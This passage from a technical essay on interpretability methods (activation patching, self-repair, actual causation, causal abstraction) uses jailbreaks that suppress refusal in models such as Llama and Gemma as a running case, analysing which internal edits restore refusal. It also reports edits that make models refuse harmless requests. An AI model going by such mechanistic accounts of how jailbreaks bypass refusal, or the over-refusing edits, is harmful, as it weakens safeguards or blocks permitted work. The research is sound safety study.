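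Chowdhury and colleagues call these results exploratory because they built and tested the vectors on the same requests and then picked the best settings. This seriously weakens predictions about what a vector would do on new requests. It matters much less for claims about the tested requests, since each patched run shows directly what the edit does on that request. On one set of 274 requests, for example, Gemma refused 253 (92.3%) after the edit, so the edit would have restored refusal on those requests but not on the other 21.

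This method changes thousands of numbers at several tokens, whereas LOCA looks for a small edit. It also uses the same vector in every run, so it cannot reveal what was particular to one request. The best results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 also required strengths of 1.5 to 3. A strength of 1 adds back exactly the average difference that the roleplay had removed, so these edits pushed the activations further than that.

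### Whether another edit would have worked

Kumar and Ahuja's case study contains two different edits for one prompt, a jailbreak that told Llama it was operating in a special developer mode. Both edits, at layer 11, restored the first token of the refusal. One, at the formatting token "assistant", strengthened a direction associated with harmful requests. The other, at a punctuation mark, weakened a direction associated with requests for computer code.

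At layer 3, the search needed five changes. The first weakened a direction that responds to generic text with no clear pattern, and others weakened directions associated with website notices and descriptions of chemical companies. The last strengthened a direction that responds to harmless questions, although one would expect weakening it to produce a refusal. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that direction.

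Both edits change activations at the "assistant" token and at the same punctuation mark, but the descriptions of their directions have little in common. Searching only layer 11 would give an investigator a simple explanation of the jailbreak, that the model failed to register the harm and treated the request as a coding task, while searching only layer 3 would give no clear explanation. The layer 3 edit might cause the same changes at layer 11, which the investigator could check by making the five changes at layer 3 and measuring activations along the two layer 11 directions.

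Matching the tokens differently can also produce different changes. When Kumar and Ahuja paired the tokens of the jailbreak and the plain request at random, LOCA worked about as well. They suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry similar safety-related information. So a successful patch at one word does not show that the word lost something its counterpart had.

To test whether an edit is unique, the investigator can forbid its changes and search the same layer again. The second search should also exclude directions that point almost the same way as the forbidden ones, or it may return nearly the same edit. If it finds another edit of similar size, the first was not unique. If it finds none, a more thorough search of a shortlist is still feasible. Trying the 100 most promising changes, singly and in pairs, takes 5,050 patched runs.

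When several edits produce the given output, what they have in common is a safer finding than any single edit. Even so, the investigator should check what the method returns on other prompts. In Llama's middle layers, LOCA mostly selected punctuation and formatting tokens regardless of the jailbreak, so getting them on another prompt reveals little about that prompt.

### Whether the missing change explains the harmful reply

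An edit can restore refusal without undoing what the jailbreak did, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Kumar and Ahuja interpret their layer 11 edit as showing that the jailbreak succeeded by suppressing a concept linked to refusal. Their patches cannot confirm this because they all go in one direction, from the plain request into the jailbreak.

The natural test is to reverse the patch by running the plain request, which the model refuses, and inserting the jailbreak's values at the same tokens and directions. If the model now complies, the difference at those sites was enough to produce compliance. If it still refuses, the difference may have contributed but was not enough by itself.

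Chowdhury and colleagues ran this test in both directions on the parts of a roleplay prompt, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 258 harmful requests. They patched each request with activations from another version of the same request rather than an average. The versions differed in whether they included the scenario or the closing instructions. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of replies that provided harmful help.

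| Patched component | Values from the version without the part | Values from the version with the part |
|---|---|---|
| Three attention heads, layer 15 (scenario) | −56.2 | +20.5 |
| Multilayer perceptron, layer 10 (closing instructions) | −33.3 | +10.9 |
| Three attention heads, layer 12 (closing instructions) | −29.5 | +1.2 |

Random groups of heads did not produce similar reductions, so the selected heads do matter. But patching the layer 12 heads prevented harmful replies far more often than the reverse patch caused them. For most requests where patching these heads prevented a harmful reply, their activations alone were not enough to produce one.

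A reverse patch can also fail because a backup component maintained the refusal, so a failure doesn't prove that the site played no part in the original reply.

### Whether the refusal came by the intended route

An edit might restore refusal by making the model recognise the request as harmful, or by making it refuse almost anything. To tell which, the investigator can apply the same edit to a prompt that keeps the jailbreak's wording but replaces the harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic.

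Chowdhury and colleagues made this comparison on requests they had not used to build the vectors. One vector moved activations towards their average when the scenario was absent. It raised refusal of harmful requests by 59 percentage points in Llama and 75 in Gemma, but it also raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 and 87.4 points respectively. In Gemma, the edit seems to cause refusal regardless of the request.

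Two neighbouring layers in the Llama average differed sharply. At layer 13, refusal rose by 78 to 97 points on harmful requests, depending on the template, and by 66 to 67 points on harmless ones. At layer 12, it rose by 29 to 34 points on harmful requests and by about 1 point or less on harmless ones. The layer 12 edit worked less often but was much more selective, so a search based only on refusal would pick layer 13, the worse site.

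The harmless requests are an imperfect control, because the roleplay had already made the replies to them worse. With one template, graders judged only 14.3% of Llama's unedited replies useful and 57.4% repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. Investigators should confirm that the model answers the harmless version properly before the edit, and read whole replies afterwards. They can also apply random patches of the same size to check whether the refusal was simply easy to trigger.

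Even a selective edit may not recreate the state in which the model normally refuses. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch between outputs and activations when they studied how a user's suggestion affects a model's moral judgement. They trained a small network to edit the activations in a middle layer so that the model would behave as if the prompt had or had not contained the suggestion. In DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, edits trained to match the target output probabilities closed 47.8% of the gap to the target output. Edits trained to match the activations from the target prompt came closer to those activations but closed only 20.4% of the gap. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, edits trained to match activations could leave the output further from the target than no edit.

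LOCA also selects its changes by their effect on the output. Kumar and Ahuja expect the patched activations to be realistic because the replacement values come from a real run, but each patch combines part of one activation with the rest of another. Grant and colleagues proved that such combinations can be values the model would never produce. Im and colleagues use their trained edits only to generate hypotheses, which they test by patching in activations the model computed on the other prompt. An investigator can test LOCA's selections the same way, by replacing the whole vector at the selected tokens.

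The investigator can also test a proposed route by blocking it. Suppose an early edit seems to restore refusal through certain later heads. The investigator makes the edit but holds those heads at their values from the original jailbreak run. If the model still refuses, the edit can restore refusal without changing those heads. Chowdhury and colleagues tried this on 32 requests with the layer 10 perceptron and the layer 12 heads from the table. Holding the heads at their original outputs left the effect of the perceptron patch unchanged, so in this test the patch did not work through those heads, although both sites influence harmful replies.

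## Showing that a component was needed

Researchers often claim that a component was necessary, meaning that the model would not have given its reply without it. Whether this is true can depend on whether later components respond to the removal or keep their values from the factual run.

### A network with a backup

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the problem:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - a), \qquad y = a + b$$

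ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network outputs A if $y$ exceeds 1.5 and B otherwise. In the factual run, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, so $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $y = 2$, and the network outputs A.

Now suppose the experimenter sets $a$ to 0. If the network recomputes $b$, it rises to 2, $y$ stays at 2, and the answer is still A. If the experimenter freezes $b$ at its factual value of 1, $y$ falls to 1 and the answer changes to B.

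Both results are true counterfactuals about the same run, so anyone who claims that $a$ was or wasn't necessary has to say whether $b$ was frozen.

Setting $b$ to 0 changes the answer to B, and no later unit can compensate. So a researcher who removes one unit at a time and lets the rest respond will find that $b$ was necessary and $a$ was not, although each supplied half of $y$.

Causal inference has names for the two measurements. The total effect of a change lets everything downstream respond. The direct effect holds every other component at its factual value, so the change can reach the output only by the direct route. In the small network,

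$$\text{total effect} = y_{a \leftarrow 0} - y = 2 - 2 = 0$$
$$\text{direct effect} = y_{a \leftarrow 0,\ b \leftarrow 1} - y = 1 - 2 = -1$$

### Self-repair in language models

Language models behave in a similar way. *The Hydra Effect* studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each other layer then contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. In the paper's examples, replacing one attention layer's output made a later attention layer contribute more.

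The late multilayer perceptrons also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the most probable token, and they lowered it less once an attention layer had stopped raising it. When the researchers removed middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier work had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it.

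Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary training text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when the later components respond, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. For unit $a$ in the small network, the same subtraction gives 1, which is complete repair.

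Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that a head's average is a poor guide to any one prompt. Removing a head that had supported the correct token sometimes raised that token's logit.

Some of the repair came from a part of the model that researchers often ignore. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds, the change in the logit is

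$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct contribution is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. It can still occur when a researcher freezes every later head and perceptron.

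This last rescaling hardly matters, though, for a claim about which token would have come first. It multiplies every token's score by the same positive factor, so it cannot change their order unless the model adds constants afterwards. It matters much more for a claim about how far a logit would have fallen.

### Corrections in the ordinary run

Direct and total effects can differ even when no backup took over. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added, even without patching. In the affected layers, the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show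 the pattern.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer was responding to the first by scaling the first layer's contribution up and down. Doubling it made the second layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the second layer push in the direction of the missing contribution, especially early in the network. They caution that this last effect may come from a separate self-repair mechanism, and that such extreme changes put the model in states it never reaches in normal use.

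Suppose a layer adds 1 to some score and the next layer subtracts 0.4 in response, which leaves 0.6. If a researcher removes the first layer's contribution and lets the next layer respond, the score falls by 0.6. If the researcher freezes the next layer, it still subtracts 0.4, and the score falls by 1. The self-repair formula gives 0.4 here, though nothing replaced the first layer's contribution. In such cases the frozen test overstates what the first layer contributed to the factual run.

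### Restoring a broken run and breaking a working one

Researchers can patch in either direction between a prompt the model completes as expected and a corrupted version of that prompt. Inserting activations from the corrupted prompt into the run on the original tests whether the replaced activations were necessary to maintain the behaviour. Inserting activations from the original prompt into the run on the corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method noising and the second denoising.

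The two tests can disagree. Suppose component C produces the answer from components A and B, and the researcher patches A alone:

| How C works | Restoring A in a broken run | Breaking A in a working run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | The answer stays wrong | The answer becomes wrong |
| C needs either A or B | The answer returns | The answer stays right |

If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't restore C because B is still corrupted. When either one is enough, C still works after A is broken because B is intact. The post *how to think about activation patching* describes the second case in language models. If many heads carry the same information, patching any one of them can restore the answer even though none of them is necessary.

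Heimersheim and Nanda also invent an example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Breaking the run identifies the head, the neuron and the input vectors for both words. Restoring identifies only the neuron, because its output in the working run already includes the effects of the earlier parts. An activation can therefore be sufficient because it carries the results of other components.

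For a claim about one prompt, the direction of patching also determines which run the result is about. Inserting an activation from the John-gives prompt into the run on the Mary-gives prompt can show that the activation would have been enough to produce "Mary" there. To find out whether the same activation was necessary for "Mary" on the John-gives prompt, the researcher has to replace it in the John-gives run and check whether the model still outputs "Mary".

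Matched prompts also limit what breaking a behavior can show. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". A component that represents only that the answer should be a country has much the same activation on both prompts, so swapping it changes little, even if the model depends on it completely. Detecting that dependence requires a replacement that removes the information, such as an activation from an unrelated prompt.

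*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses breaking and restoring together to sort the connections in a circuit by how their effects combine. Breaking finds all the connections that are needed jointly but misses some that can substitute for one another, while restoring does the reverse. Both find connections whose effects add together. The sorting assumes that the components feed the output directly, because intermediate steps make the effects hard to separate.

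When a claim is about a single answer, components whose effects add can look like either of the other two arrangements. Suppose two components each add 1 to a score, and removing one doesn't change what anything else contributes. Removing either one then changes the answer if that answer requires a score above 1.5, but not if it requires only a score above 0.5.

### Redundant causes and chains that break

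Philosophers met these difficulties long before anyone patched a transformer. Mueller applies two of their puzzles to neural networks.

Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so testing each throw separately suggests that neither caused the damage. This is called overdetermination. A researcher who removes a model's components one at a time could likewise miss two components when either alone is enough to produce the output.

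Backup heads are closer to a variant called preemption. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's rock hits nothing, but his would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Mueller writes that simple ablation would still find the first cause and miss the second. Ablation finds the first cause only if the backup is imperfect, as it usually is in the measurements above. If the backup is perfect, removing the first cause also leaves the output unchanged, as with unit $a$.

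He acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of parallel causes in these models usually add up, so removing one cause changes the logits at least slightly, even if the answer stays the same.

The other puzzle is that dependence does not always carry through a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder, and survival depended on ducking. But survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

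In the small network too, changing $a$ from 1 to 0 changes $b$, and changing $b$ from 1 to 0 changes the answer, but changing $a$ does not change the answer. So even after showing that one head affects a second and that the second affects the reply, a researcher still has to patch the first head and check whether the reply changes.

Mueller takes from Halpern two conditions that together guarantee that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. Some value of A must produce each possible value of B, and every path from A to C must pass through B. Then, if another value of B would change C, some value of A produces that value, and no other path can cancel the effect. The small network fails the second condition because $a$ also feeds $y$ directly. A whole layer's residual stream across all positions satisfies it for anything earlier in the model, but a single head or neuron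 rarely does.

Ignoring links that do not affect the final output can also leave an explanation incomplete. Earlier researchers had traced how Pythia-70M, a very small model, continues a numbered list with "4". Their circuit contained a feature for "next item in a sequence" with nothing feeding into it, because they had kept only parts that measurably changed the output. Mueller repeated the search, this time looking for parts that changed that feature's activation. He found a chain of features that detect individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Someone explaining how the model arrived at "4" would want to include that chain, whether or not removing each link changes the answer.

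### The Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause

*The Hydra Effect* ends by asking which layer was responsible for the answer if one layer produced it but others would have done so had the first not. The paper suggests looking to theories of actual causation.

Halpern and Pearl's definition has gone through several versions. In the simplest, which Halpern published in 2015, an activation $h_0$ is an actual cause of the output $y_0$ if it meets three conditions:

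1. Both occurred in the factual run.
2. There is an alternative value $h'$, and a set $W$ of other variables, such that the output would have been different had $h$ been $h'$ while everything in $W$ kept its factual value $w_0$:
$$y_{h \leftarrow h',\ W \leftarrow w_0}(x_0) \neq y_0$$
3. No smaller part of $h$ would pass the same test.

The set $W$ may be empty, so anything whose removal changes the output by itself passes the second condition.

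In the small network, $a = 1$ is a cause of answer A under this definition. Both occurred, and setting $a$ to 0 while $b$ is frozen at 1 changes the answer. Because $a$ is a single number, no smaller part of it could be the cause instead. Unit $b$ also qualifies, without anything being frozen. Both units that contributed are therefore causes under the definition, whereas removing one unit at a time identified only $b$.

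It also handles preemption well. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If the experimenter holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause. The boulder doesn't count as a cause of the hiker's survival either, because the hiker lives without it whether or not the experimenter holds the ducking fixed.

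The versions of the definition disagree when Suzy and Billy throw at the same time and either throw would break the bottle. Under the 2015 definition, we can hold Billy's throw only at its actual value. The bottle then breaks even without Suzy's throw, so her throw alone is not a cause. The two throws together are a cause, because the bottle survives if both are absent. Under earlier versions, we can also set other variables to values they did not have, subject to further conditions. We can then suppose that Billy did not throw, which makes Suzy's throw a cause by itself. Similarly, if two heads each suffice for an output, each head counts as a cause under an earlier version, while only the pair does under the 2015 definition.

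Another objection to freezing is that, with $x_2 = 2$, the small network never has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ together without intervention. Freezing creates a network whose second unit no longer reacts to the first. This helps show what each unit contributed, but not what would happen if an engineer deleted $a$ and left the rest of the network alone.

As with existence claims, the researcher has to limit which values $h'$ can take in advance. Otherwise nearly every activation at the final token position would count as an actual cause of nearly every output.

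Searching for $W$ takes a lot of computation. For a head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, $W$ could include any of the 132 heads in later layers, which gives $2^{132}$ possible sets, or about 5 × 10³⁹, without counting the perceptrons. Each additional component doubles the number. One set that works is enough to establish a cause, but ruling a component out may require testing every set. Mueller considers that intractable and suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time and can miss combinations that only work together.

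### Testing necessity on one prompt

A researcher can learn a lot from two patched runs that replace the component's output with the same value. In one run, all later components respond to the change, and in the other, they keep the outputs they had in the unpatched run.

| Later components respond | Later components frozen | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The component was needed, and its direct contribution was enough to matter |
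| Answer stays | Answer changes | Later components replaced the contribution or stopped correcting it |
| Answer changes | Answer stays | The component mattered through its effect on later components |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | Neither test shows that the component was needed, though another may duplicate it |

When the answer changes only if the later components are frozen, the researcher can look for the backup by comparing each later component's output in the factual run with its output in the run where it was free to respond. The components whose outputs changed most are candidates. Freezing these one at a time, with everything else free to respond, shows which ones kept the answer from changing. In the small network, this identifies $b$.

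Finding duplicate components requires removing them together. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Testing every pair on one prompt is feasible, but testing larger groups soon requires a shortlist. Heimersheim and Nanda's restoring test can help create one because it identifies components that are sufficient by themselves.

Before calling a later component a backup, the researcher should check that it supports the answer when the original is gone. A perceptron that stops suppressing the answer also raises the answer's logit, but without supporting it. The difference matters when trying to disable a harmful behaviour, because removing a backup along with the original weakens the behaviour further, while removing a component that suppresses the behaviour could strengthen it.

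A careful necessity claim might then read, with an invented head number: "On this prompt, with the head's output replaced by its average and all later components free to respond, the model would still have refused. With the same replacement but head 10.2 frozen at its output from the original run, the model would have complied." This claim specifies the replacement and what was frozen, and anyone with the model can check it.

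### Many circuits and "the circuit"

The same problem arises for whole circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could perform a task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one set, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections.

On indirect object identification, the task in the shopping sentences, they found one circuit of 1,158 connections and another of 1,289. Each scored the right name higher than the wrong one on every test prompt. The two shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of all those in either. Twenty searches with the penalty produced circuits that averaged 99.6% accuracy and had just 11 connections in common.

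One might hope that those 11 are the essential core, and they do score over 90% by themselves. Chen, Jin and colleagues narrowed them down to a chain of three connections, which runs from the input through the first perceptron and one late attention head to the output. It scored 86.7% alone. They then removed these three connections from the otherwise complete model:

| Removed from the full model | Accuracy |
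|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single connection was necessary for the model's accuracy, but removing any two of the three made accuracy collapse. A researcher who removed only one connection at a time would have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered. The pattern is odd for a chain, because removing any one link should break it. The collapse after a second removal must involve other routes that use the same connections. A single connection could still have been necessary on the one or two prompts in a thousand where removing it changed the answer.

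Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backups, which become active only after damage. However, their main experiment runs a circuit with everything else set to zero. This shows that the circuit can do the task in that condition, but not that the intact model relies on it.

Their own figures show how much the surroundings matter. The second circuit succeeds alone, and about 93% of its connections lie outside the first. Most of it therefore remained when they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, yet accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between two names. Either the few shared connections were crucial, or the other active connections interfered.

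The choice of score also affects how many different circuits a search finds. With another search method, the two least similar circuits overlapped by only 6% when circuits had to get the task right, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Many sets of connections can choose correctly between two names. Matching the probabilities is a stricter requirement, but the search still found more than one circuit that met it.

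This makes the phrase "the circuit" hard to defend, since it implies that there is only one, which Joshi and colleagues treat as a further claim. If researchers find a set of connections that reproduces one reply, they can call it a circuit sufficient for that reply and say what the rest of the network was doing at the time. To say that the model needed those connections, they have to remove them from the complete model and run the prompt again.

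## From an activation to a concept, and tests against known answers

The claims tested so far are about vectors, heads and connections. Most people who read an interpretability result want a claim about meaning, such as "had the model taken the request to be harmful, it would have refused". A patched run can show what the model would have output with a different vector at some site, but it can't show that the vector represents "harmful".

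To support the claim about harm, the patch has to change that one thing and nothing else that affects the reply. In the patch that made a model complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Paris", the vector over "Tower" may encode that the landmark is in Paris, but it may also encode which landmark it is. The patched output could therefore show what the model would say if it took the Colosseum to be in Paris, or if it mistook the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Asking the patched model when the landmark was built would help to distinguish the two.

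A label can also be too narrow. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a trained bird pecks at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson would be misleading, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, a vector that someone labels "asks about explosives" might restore refusal only because it marks requests as harmful in general.

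### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction lets researchers test such labels. The researcher writes a high-level model, a short algorithm whose variables have meanings, and chooses a mapping, or alignment, that assigns each variable to a site in the network. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching patch in the network, and check whether both give the same answer.

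Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The algorithm has two intermediate variables. $Y_1$ is True when the first pair matches, and $Y_2$ is True when the second pair does. They built a small neural network by hand to follow this algorithm, with four neurons for $Y_1$ and four for $Y_2$.

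Suppose the network receives pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, where only the second pair matches. Setting $Y_2$ in the algorithm to its value on the source input makes both variables True, so the algorithm's answer becomes True. Overwriting the network's four $Y_2$ neurons with their values from the source run also changes its answer to True. This paired test is called an interchange intervention. Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, and so 6,561 pairs of inputs for testing either variable alone. Geiger and colleagues' network agrees with the algorithm on every pair of inputs.

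The neurons hold only numbers, so the researcher needs a rule for which values count as True. Geiger and colleagues run the algorithm and the network on the same input and label the neurons' values with the value of the algorithm's variable. This labelling fails if two inputs produce identical neuron values but different values of the variable. Otherwise, the label is a stipulation, and the interchange interventions test whether the network's later layers use the neurons' values as the label implies.

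Mueller and colleagues apply the same test to addition in language models. Their algorithm includes a variable for whether to carry a one. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1, while in 30 + 47 it is 0. If the algorithm computes 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, it gives 32 instead of 42. If a site in the language model holds the carry, replacing its activation on 17 + 25 with its activation on 30 + 47 should make the model answer "32".

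The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of pairs on which the two answers agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{H}_{C \leftarrow C(s_i)}(x_i) = \mathcal{M}_{h \leftarrow h(s_i)}(x_i)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $\mathcal{M}$ is the network, $x_i$ is the prompt whose run the experimenter alters, and $s_i$ is the source prompt. $C(s_i)$ and $h(s_i)$ are the values of the concept variable and the activation on the source prompt. If every $s_i$ is the same as $x_i$, the patches change nothing, and the score only measures how often the network and the algorithm agree without patching.

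### What 90% leaves open

Interchange accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. Suppose an experimenter tests 50 prompts with 20 source prompts each, and 900 of the 1,000 pairs agree. Every prompt might fail with two of its 20 sources, or 45 prompts might agree with every source while the other five never agree. In the second case, the explanation scores 90% but would mislead someone investigating one of those five prompts, because it is always wrong about them.

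The remedy is to run the interchange interventions on the prompt in question. If the answers agree for all 20 randomly sampled sources, then with 95% confidence they would agree for at least 86% of the population they were drawn from.

Some pairs are also too easy because the source prompt has the same value of the concept as the original prompt. If the concept has two equally common values and the experimenter draws source prompts at random, this happens about half the time. For these pairs the algorithm predicts no change, so a patch that does nothing passes. A score of 90% could therefore be the average of 100% on these pairs and 80% on the pairs where the answer should change. Experimenters can avoid this problem by reporting the two kinds of pair separately.

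Mueller and colleagues leave out every example on which the model answers either prompt wrongly, so a high score is evidence only about how the model gets answers right. Investigators usually want to explain a failure, such as a harmful reply. The model can produce errors differently from correct answers, as shown by the circuits that reproduced GPT-2 Small's correct answers but not its errors.

Geiger and colleagues' theory lets the researcher choose how to measure disagreement, which patches to include, and how to combine the results, so averaging is only one option. They mention earlier work that uses the largest disagreement instead. If the largest disagreement is small, the explanation holds approximately for every tested pair, including those that involve the prompt under investigation.

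### Whether activations determine their own labels

Joshi and colleagues raise an objection about identifiability that applies even when agreement is perfect. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence is enough to determine it. Hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish form an equivalence class, and a researcher can know which class contains the correct hypothesis without knowing which hypothesis it is.

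Suppose a site holds two numbers, $s$ for sentiment and $t$ for topic. A researcher who does not know this re-expresses them as

$$u = \frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s-t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Either pair of numbers is enough to recover the activation exactly, so a method that scores coordinates only by how well they reconstruct the activation will score $s$ and $t$ no higher than the other pair.

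The choice matters when the researcher patches one coordinate. Suppose a positive review has $s = 1$ and $t = 0$, and a negative review on the same topic has $s = -1$ and $t = 0$. The first then has $u = v = 0.71$ and the second has $u = v = -0.71$. Replacing only $u$ in the first review with its value from the second gives $u = -0.71$ and $v = 0.71$, which means $s = 0$ and $t = -1$. The patch makes the sentiment neutral and changes the topic, even though the two reviews had the same topic. A researcher who had labelled $u$ "sentiment" would report a false counterfactual about sentiment.

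The sparsity of a sparse autoencoder's features narrows the choice, but Joshi and colleagues say it does not guarantee a unique answer. Good automatic descriptions of the features don't settle the matter either, because such descriptions can score highly even on random structure. Joshi and colleagues likewise call a steering vector that reliably produces refusal a "control handle", but not necessarily the model's refusal variable.

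Variation in the data can fix the labels. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in several concepts. If the pairs vary enough, and the method's other assumptions hold, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, though not their order or scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

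One pragmatic reply, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and colleagues, is that interpretability researchers should choose test tasks on which success would help with their real goal, and judge a method by its results. Someone who wants a model to give fewer harmful replies may not need to know whether a vector really represents harm if adding it has that effect. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would hold on that task but fail on others. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which have failed when the kind of text changed.

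Geiger and colleagues offer a different defence, treating any way of dividing a network into meaningful parts as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. On this view, researchers don't need a guarantee in advance that their coordinates are right, because bad coordinates will fail interchange tests. The coordinate $u$, for example, would fail if tested on prompts that ask about the topic.

This defence is only as good as the test prompts. If they include no question about the topic, or if topic and sentiment always change together, $u$ may pass every test. The objection does not affect claims that leave the concept out, such as "With $u$ at this value, the model would have given this output", which remains true under any label. Replacing the whole vector also gives the same result in either set of coordinates. The label adds predictions about other prompts and other questions, so a researcher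 needs to check those predictions before using it.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Anthropic tried to name the concepts behind one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers drew an attribution graph for this prompt, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The features came from a trained substitute for the model's perceptrons. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

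To test this reading, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The graph holds attention patterns fixed at their values on this prompt, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why the attention heads attended to those positions.

The swap supports the claim that, with those features at those strengths, the model would have said "Sacramento" on this prompt. More evidence is needed to show that it would have said so had it taken Dallas to be in California, because the California features might promote the word "Sacramento" directly. The researchers made similar swaps with other places and got the matching capitals, as we would expect if the features represent places and a later step looks up their capitals. Another check would be to make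 the California swap in a prompt that asks for the state's governor or its largest city. If the model still answered "Sacramento", the label "California" would be wrong.

The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases came from these successes. The Dallas example therefore shows only that a single prompt can have a readable, testable chain of concepts. A graph drawn for a new harmful reply will probably not give such insight.

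### Testing methods where the answer is known

Researchers can check whether a method finds the true mechanism by testing it on a model they built or trained to use a known mechanism. Geiger and colleagues did this with their shapes network, and Liu and Chen did it by planting hidden pathways.

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, includes a model they trained to perform indirect object identification with a particular circuit. They tested how well different methods ranked the circuit's connections above the model's other connections. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

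The best method scored 0.81. Patching every connection individually and measuring the exact effect scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random rankings. Yet on GPT-2 Small, whose true circuit is unknown, exact patching had the best score for matching the model's average behaviour on the same task. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results were uneven because it was slow, so they used fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when several change together. This result comes from one small trained model, but it is a reason not to treat a good behavioural score as proof that a method has found the mechanism.

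The other half of the benchmark tests concept labels in ordinary models. For each task, Mueller and colleagues wrote an algorithm and used pairs of prompts for which its different variables predict different answers. Suppose the right answer to the original multiple-choice question is D. The source question labels its options P, Q, R and S, and the right answer is the second, Q. Patching a site that holds the answer's *position* should give "B", the original question's second label, while patching a site that holds the *label* should give "Q".

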